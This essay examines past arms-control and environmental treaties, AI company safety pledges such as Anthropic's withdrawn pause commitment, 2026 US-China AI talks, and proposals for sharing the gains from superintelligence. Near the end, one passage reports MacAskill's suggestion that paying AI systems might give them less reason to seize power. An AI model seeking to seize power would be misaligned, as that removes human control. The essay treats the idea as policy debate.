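The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Members of the convention could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

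Biopreparat's secrecy is a warning against relying on whistleblowers. If 1,000 people knew its real purpose and each had a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that all of them would stay silent for even one year would have been about 1 in 23,000. The secret lasted roughly 15 years. People in a police state are evidently much less likely to talk than that, and a secret AI project might need far fewer people.

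The nuclear treaties of the following decades were much harder to cheat on. New START, signed in 2010, limited the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Both countries met the limits by the 2018 deadline. They also had less reason to cheat, because a hundred extra warheads would have made little difference to a country that already had over a thousand.

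New START had good inspections, but it did not survive bad relations between the United States and Russia. The two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of covid-19 and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. According to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026), Trump, Xi and Putin reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks in November 2026.

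### Paying others to join

Two of the treaties offered countries something in return for restraint. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they could get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the weaker countries mostly kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, which was precise enough for inspectors to check. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because the United States promised to defend its allies. The main exception is North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty's five nuclear powers have done less to keep their promise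 to work toward disarmament, which was vague and had no deadline. They and the other nuclear-armed countries have cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed.

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the seven agreements. Richer members paid developing countries' extra costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals with safer ones, and gave them ten more years to do it. Members also restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. When scientists measured unexpected emissions of a banned chemical in 2018, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

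But the Montreal Protocol was an unusually easy promise to keep. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the US about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that the benefits would exceed $1 trillion even if the US cut its emissions alone. The US would therefore have gained by acting whatever other countries did. A government that expects to win an AI race is likely to think that keeping a promise to share the benefits or hold back would leave it worse off.

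### How far the comparison goes

The agreements that lasted gave their members continuing benefits, and no member could become dominant by leaving. Inspections helped, but the Washington Naval Treaty lasted 14 years without any because battleships are hard to hide. None of the arms treaties restrained a major power for long after it decided it would be better off without them. Japan left the naval treaty in the 1930s, the US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly running a biological weapons program.

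Seven famous agreements are too few to show how often such promises succeed. An agreement can also be useful without lasting forever. Fourteen years would be more than enough for a pause during a two-year intelligence explosion, but far too short for a promise to divide the solar system. If technological change gradually undermines treaties, an agreement might fail sooner during an intelligence explosion, because fourteen years of change at ten times the normal speed would take about 17 months.

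Ukraine's experience is a more direct test of a promise to respect sovereignty. After the Soviet collapse, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads remained on Ukrainian territory, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the US and the UK promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine had given up weapons it could not get back in return for a promise about how a stronger country would behave later, and a country that gave up its AI programme for a similar promise would take the same risk.

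Some evidence points the other way. The US was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use its bombs to force the Soviet Union to submit. But it had only about ten bombs in mid-1946, and Soviet armies were in central Europe. The US might have shown less restraint if victory had been easy and certain, as superintelligence might make it.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

AI companies have also made advance promises. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

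The charter gives a good reason for this promise, that a race late in AI development might leave no time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI also made the promise when nobody knew who would be ahead. But OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were to success. It could avoid ever helping anyone by concluding that no rival was careful enough.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited this promise to help a rival and the cap on investors' returns as ways the company's structure gave it good incentives. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025. In April 2026, its chief executive published five new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), and the promise isn't among them. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding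 further with our work".

This could lead to a joint pause, which might be more useful than helping a single rival. But it is a prediction about what OpenAI will need to do, with no trigger and no promise to stop competing.

OpenAI has left the status of the old promise unclear. The charter was still on its website in June 2026, but that month OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guided its work. Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but the post doesn't mention the earlier promise or explain its absence.

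### Pledges to pause

Other promises concern what a company will do if its own AI becomes too dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those limits.

Anthropic made a similar promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The policy defined levels of ability and the precautions each would require, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

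Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026, after 29 months. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation had influenced the decision.

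The remaining promises depend on Anthropic's competitors. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
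| All close competitors have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and some competitors are careless | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

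This is a sensible strategy for a trust dilemma, but it leaves Anthropic free to continue in a close race, when a promise is most needed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take the fewest precautions when the race is close.

Anthropic had loosened some details earlier. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, eight days before activating its security standard for the next generation of models, it decided that the standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, because the dangers at that level did not justify it. In July 2026 it clarified that a model would not count as highly capable merely because AI was greatly speeding up research, if overall progress was not accelerating. Each change may have been reasonable, but a trigger only loosely binds a company that can redefine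 it as it gets close.

Some changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic must now publish regular reports on its models' risks. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. These measures help outsiders see what Anthropic is doing but don't let them stop it. Anthropic's board can still change the policy after consulting the trust.

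People had relied on the original pledge. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any AI company's safety promises.

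Anthropic may be right that a careful company would achieve little by pausing alone, and it made the change publicly. But it could have foreseen in 2023 that its competitors might not pause. An unconditional promise was easy to make while the danger was distant, and Anthropic withdrew it as it became harder to keep. Companies that want others to rely on their promises could write them into contracts that can't be changed without an outsider's consent. They could also make the promises binding only once every major competitor has signed, as in the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues proposed.

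### What the US and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In May, in Beijing, they announced a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Neither government's summary mentioned the two countries' competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The two leaders had discussed AI, though. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson offered in July to work with the US to carry out what they had agreed about it.

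The September meeting in Washington produced more. The main American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The key passage, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of what both countries would now call super intelligence. The next exchange was due by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident.

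China's account has a different emphasis. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Stan also quotes a warning from Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

On 19 November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the account doesn't say they agreed to. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two agreed on "minimum guardrails", which Xinhua's account doesn't mention, and discussed superintelligence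 without defining it.

The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions either. The idea extends a November 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

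None of these published texts contains a promise to share the benefits of AI, delay claims in space or halt a technology. The closest is the September reference to "risks and benefits", but only as a subject for discussion.

The talks could still lead to further agreements. The US and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, and that August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But they didn't agree to limit their missiles until 1972. The US and China don't have nine years if the pioneers who warned in September 2026 are right that AI could do most complex AI research within two years.

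### Is a larger bargain possible?

Before the Beijing summit, Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that the United States and China should not attempt a grand bargain that broadly ended competition over AI. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) called such a bargain "neither realistic nor desirable" and also rejected trading American chips for Chinese safety promises.

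Singer wants narrow talks on extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. The first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, failed because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. Since then, Chinese researchers have taken these risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for them, and an Anthropic co-founder said the results resembled his company's. The two countries could compare testing methods without revealing the prompts that extract dangerous information.

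Other writers see more room for cooperation. A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai considers the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and thinks the May summit made the dialogue more pragmatic. The Atlantic Council's September article expressed doubt that Trump and Xi would slow AI down, but advised readers not to rule it out. Goldstein and Salib's proposed joint lab would go much further than anything either government has discussed.

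Recent events favour Singer's view of what is realistic. Trump and Xi both rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described a clear split between the two presidents. BigGo Finance reports that the US had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Trump would also face opposition at home to a more generous deal. Before the September summit, the conservative Heritage Foundation (2026) urged him to preserve American leverage on technology instead of trading it for temporary stability.

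American law adds another obstacle. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. A president can make a weaker agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. China would have to weigh that risk before giving up anything it couldn't recover.

Singer objects to a bargain that would end most competition over AI now. An advance agreement could let companies keep competing and leave chip controls in place, and settle only what the winner would owe the loser. Such a promise would be easier to negotiate than a halt, though no easier to enforce. The narrow talks that Singer recommends could also help, because a promise that takes effect when AI reaches some level of ability needs a test for that level that both countries trust.

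## Is it wise to make such commitments early, and who should decide?

Even if the US and China could agree on a larger bargain, they might regret it. Nobody has seen an economy run by superintelligence, so neither government knows what it would be giving away. A promise to refrain from irreversible actions leaves the division of resources to people who will know more, instead of fixing it permanently now.

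Refusing to divide resources early keeps options open only if nobody seizes the resources in the meantime. Without a deal, the winner of an AI race might divide them alone. A division also settles who will control the resources while leaving their use open, so a country with two fifths of the stars could still think for a thousand years before using them. In Forethought's 2026 analysis, Moorhouse argues that even two independent systems would be better than one, because people could compare them and groups with different moral views could trade with each other.

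### The long reflection

The best-known case for waiting comes from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first make its risk of self-destruction low and keep it low. People would then spend a period of "long reflection" working out what kind of future they want. They would wait until after that to take bold steps that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology.

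MacAskill's main reason is that past generations were confident about moral views that now seem appalling. In an interview reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he gives the example of Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating what matters for 10,000 years. If humanity lasted a billion years, that would be like spending seven hours of an 80-year life deciding what to do with the rest. The delay would make about one in 550,000 otherwise reachable galaxies unreachable.

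People may also overestimate how ready they are for such commitments. The online essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad. If so, two governments could feel wise enough to divide the universe and be wrong.

MacAskill has since become less attached to a very long wait. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", a society that is on track for an excellent future without having decided what that future is. He adds that the reflection might be short, because superintelligence could do so much thinking. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he suggests that his proposed one-month pause could be extended step by step into a longer reflection.

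In another of the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill also considered first giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe, then letting them trade. He guessed that each would get a thousand galaxies, but Ord's later estimate of what people could reach implies about two each. MacAskill expected a fairly good outcome, though he worried that if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might miss it.

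### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson argues against the long reflection in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). He points out that irreversible change is common and often comes from many small choices in the same direction. Nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, for example, but rebuilding all those cities would now be enormously expensive. Preventing every such change for centuries would take far more control over people's lives than preventing a nuclear war. Hanson thinks a body with that much control would be a "world government".

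He also fears that the reflection would never end. People who grew up in an unchanging world might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

In a later review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson warns that any authority strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself lock in a set of values. MacAskill acknowledges part of this problem in his book. He calls it the "lock-in paradox" because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in. He thinks that without such institutions, the ideologies best at winning wars would eventually suppress the others. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under a central authority than under competition.

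*Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, an essay by Felix Stocker, adds that humanity might have to make the biggest decisions before the reflection could begin. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, but whether to create one is the kind of question that people were supposed to reflect on first. Stocker argues that using computers to reflect quickly might not solve this problem. By one estimate, a planet-sized computer could do as much thinking in a millionth of a second as humans have done in all of history. But countries could still race while someone built it, and Stocker doubts that moral questions have answers that more computing would find.

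These objections are strong against stopping all irreversible change, but much weaker against a few specific bans. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. A ban on interstellar probes or mirror bacteria would do that and affect almost nothing else. Ord, too, wants only the minimum binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

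MIRI's proposed halt on superintelligence is harder to defend against Hanson's criticism, because it would restrict research and the ownership of computers, possibly for decades. MacAskill's essay on bootstrapping describes how such powers could grow. Rulers whose power was secure for ten years could use that time to extend it by another 20, and then another 40. An expiry date on the halt would make this harder, but it might also restart the race to superintelligence.

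### Safeguards, and how they could fail

Governments might avoid regretting an early deal by building in protection against their own mistakes. Moorhouse discusses several safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. As a warning, he cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about stock markets and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums. A small group of insiders became extremely rich, partly through the vouchers and partly because the government later gave well-connected banks stakes in some of the country's best companies in return for loans. The voucher scheme shows that an equal division may not last long if people can sell their shares before they know what they are worth.

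Moorhouse first suggests letting people make a deal only if they pass a test showing that they understand it. He admits that it would be hard to agree on a pass mark, as it already is for decisions about euthanasia and organ donation. A test might have protected Russians who didn't know what a voucher was, but not those who knew and needed the money for food. Similarly, a poor country in a debt crisis could understand a deal to sell its claim to future AI wealth and still accept it. For such sellers, a ban on early sales would work better than a test.

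Another safeguard is to let a judge cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties made it. Courts already cancel some contracts signed under threat or because of a serious mistake, but poor judgement alone is not enough. Moorhouse would consider broader grounds, and suggests that the parties could name a future AI model as the judge. The judge would have to distinguish a deal that was unwise from one that only turned out badly. Someone whose house never burns down may regret buying insurance, but buying it was still sensible.

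Between countries, this safeguard could destroy the agreement. The winner of an AI race would have a strong incentive to argue that it had misjudged the terms, and might control the AI judging the case. A treaty could allow only the weaker side to ask for cancellation, but the stronger side might then refuse to sign.

Moorhouse thinks a cap might be more robust. For example, people could be free to trade away up to 10% of whatever they eventually receive, which would limit how much they could lose in a foolish deal. The table applies caps of different sizes to his model of the US and China, with even odds and logarithmic utility, but the calculations are not his.

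| Share of its 10,000 units that the winner hands over | Guaranteed units that each country would value as much as the deal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 3,000 |
| 25% | 4,330 |
| 50% | 5,000 |

A 10% cap would preserve more than half the value of an even split, because the first few units matter most to a loser who would otherwise have almost nothing. It would do much less to prevent domination or a race. In Tan's example, both countries rush to deploy AGI once its value reaches 20, and promising the second country a tenth of the benefits raises that threshold only to 25.

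### Dividing what belongs to everyone

None of these safeguards helps people who have no part in the deal. In 1494, 15 months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal agreed to divide newly found lands along a line through the Atlantic, with Spain getting those to the west and Portugal those to the east. They knew very little about these lands and did not consult the people who lived there. France, England and the Netherlands later ignored the line.

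A company that promises to share its future profits is giving away something that would belong to it, but if the US and China divided the asteroids, they would be dividing something that neither owns and that the Outer Space Treaty bars them from claiming. They could more legitimately promise to limit how much each would use, and leave ownership to a wider agreement.

Most countries already have little influence over decisions about AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a survey of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety. The United Kingdom, South Korea and France hosted the early AI summits. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds a "glaring absence" of leadership from the countries where most people live, though it calls India's role as the next host promising.

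Rich countries can be left out too. After the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, García Herrero (2026) complained in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that Europe had no part in the talks. The president of the European Commission had endorsed slowing frontier AI nine days before the summit, with no visible effect on the talks. García Herrero fears that the US and China will manage incidents between themselves while each leads its own group of countries. China has already founded one, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which focuses on open-source models and poorer countries.

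A permanent division of the benefits would bind future people, who can't take part in negotiating it. AI systems may also have interests that deserve protection, though nobody knows. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that AI systems might be given the right to own themselves and be paid for their work. This could be fair to them and might also give them less reason to seize power. But giving every mind an equal share would be dangerous if AI systems could copy themselves, because they would soon be entitled to nearly everything.

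The US and China could instead set aside some resources for others and leave the details until later. In Moorhouse's model, both could easily accept this if they do it early. At even odds, they could reserve 2,000 of the 10,000 units for everyone else and keep 4,000 each, which is 40 times the least that either would accept. If the US had a 99% chance of winning, only 879 units would remain after each side got the least it would accept, so a reserve of 2,000 would make at least one of them prefer to race. Outsiders therefore have as much reason as the weaker superpower to want an early deal.

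### How many countries should sign?

Wider membership would make a deal fairer but harder to reach. Suppose every country had to approve the terms, and each had an independent 95% chance of doing so. Two countries would agree 90% of the time, ten would agree 60% of the time, and 40 only 13%. Real countries influence one another, which could improve these odds, but any of them could also hold out for better terms.

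Existing talks suggest that this is a real problem. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how, at first, mainly developed countries backed one UN resolution on AI and mainly developing countries backed a rival one. All members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, did adopt a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, despite strong opposition from countries including Russia and Iran during the negotiations. But the recommendation isn't binding, and the US took part only as an observer.

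Scher and colleagues propose a two-country council for their halt, partly because a smaller council could change the rules faster. They expect to add countries that have power over AI development, such as those that make essential equipment. This is practical, but it rewards bargaining power and gives nothing to people who have none, such as a girl in an Azerbaijani village.

Powerful actors also have a selfish reason to include more countries. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for wide participation may be that AI rules won't work unless they are global, since dangerous projects could move to countries the rules don't cover.

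The US and China could therefore negotiate the core of an agreement alone, guarantee a minimum to everyone else, and invite other countries to join on published terms. Other countries would have to rely on the two superpowers' willingness to honour that guarantee.

### Does planning to share accept the race?

Some critics think that negotiating over the gains from superintelligence treats its creation as inevitable. Scher and colleagues consider halting development the only acceptable response to the danger of AI takeover. They cite a late-2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. On this view, diplomats who negotiate over how to share the gains are neglecting the more urgent task of stopping the race to build superintelligence.

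Agreeing to share the benefits could even make governments more willing to risk building superintelligence. In Moorhouse's model, two countries each have 10 units today. Suppose that building superintelligence might cause a catastrophe that left both with 1 unit, and that they could instead agree not to build it. With an even chance of winning the race, each would prefer not to build it if the chance of catastrophe was above 50%. If they had already agreed to an even split, that limit would rise to about 73%. Both limits are unrealistically high, because the model treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. But a larger guaranteed reward would raise the limit however bad the catastrophe was.

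The two countries could avoid this by making the split depend on a joint decision that superintelligence was safe to build. A country that went ahead alone would lose its share. That penalty would be hard to enforce against a winner, but so would a halt.

Promises to share benefits can also make it easier for the leading country to slow down. MacAskill suggests that China might let the US go through an intelligence explosion alone in return for credible promises to share the benefits and respect China's sovereignty. With no close rival, the US could take its time. He recognises that this might leave one government dangerously powerful, so he wants several companies or institutions to share power within the leading country.

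He also suggests that the US could promise to limit how much new power generation it builds each year, in the hope that China would do the same. The critics are right that a sharing agreement without limits on development could be harmful, but that is a reason to negotiate both together.

### What if there is no explosion?

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that governments would be preparing for something that may never happen. Hanson has long doubted that AI will suddenly give anyone enough power to take over the world. If he is right, a sharing agreement might waste diplomats' time. It might also do harm, because a government that hears constant talk of decisive advantage may decide it should get one first.

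A small chance of an explosion could still justify a deal. Suppose a country in Moorhouse's model thinks there is only a 1% chance that either side will become dominant, and that otherwise both will keep their 10 units. If it expected the winner to honour an even split, it would be willing to give up almost 4% of what it has today to secure that agreement. This figure depends on the model's assumption about how much the country dislikes risk, but signing would probably require giving up far less.

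A country that promises to share its gains only if an intelligence explosion makes it dominant will owe nothing if no explosion comes. But if it halts AI research, it will lose the medicines and economic growth that ordinary progress would have brought. Someone who doubts that an explosion is coming therefore has good reason to oppose a halt, but much less reason to oppose a promise to share.
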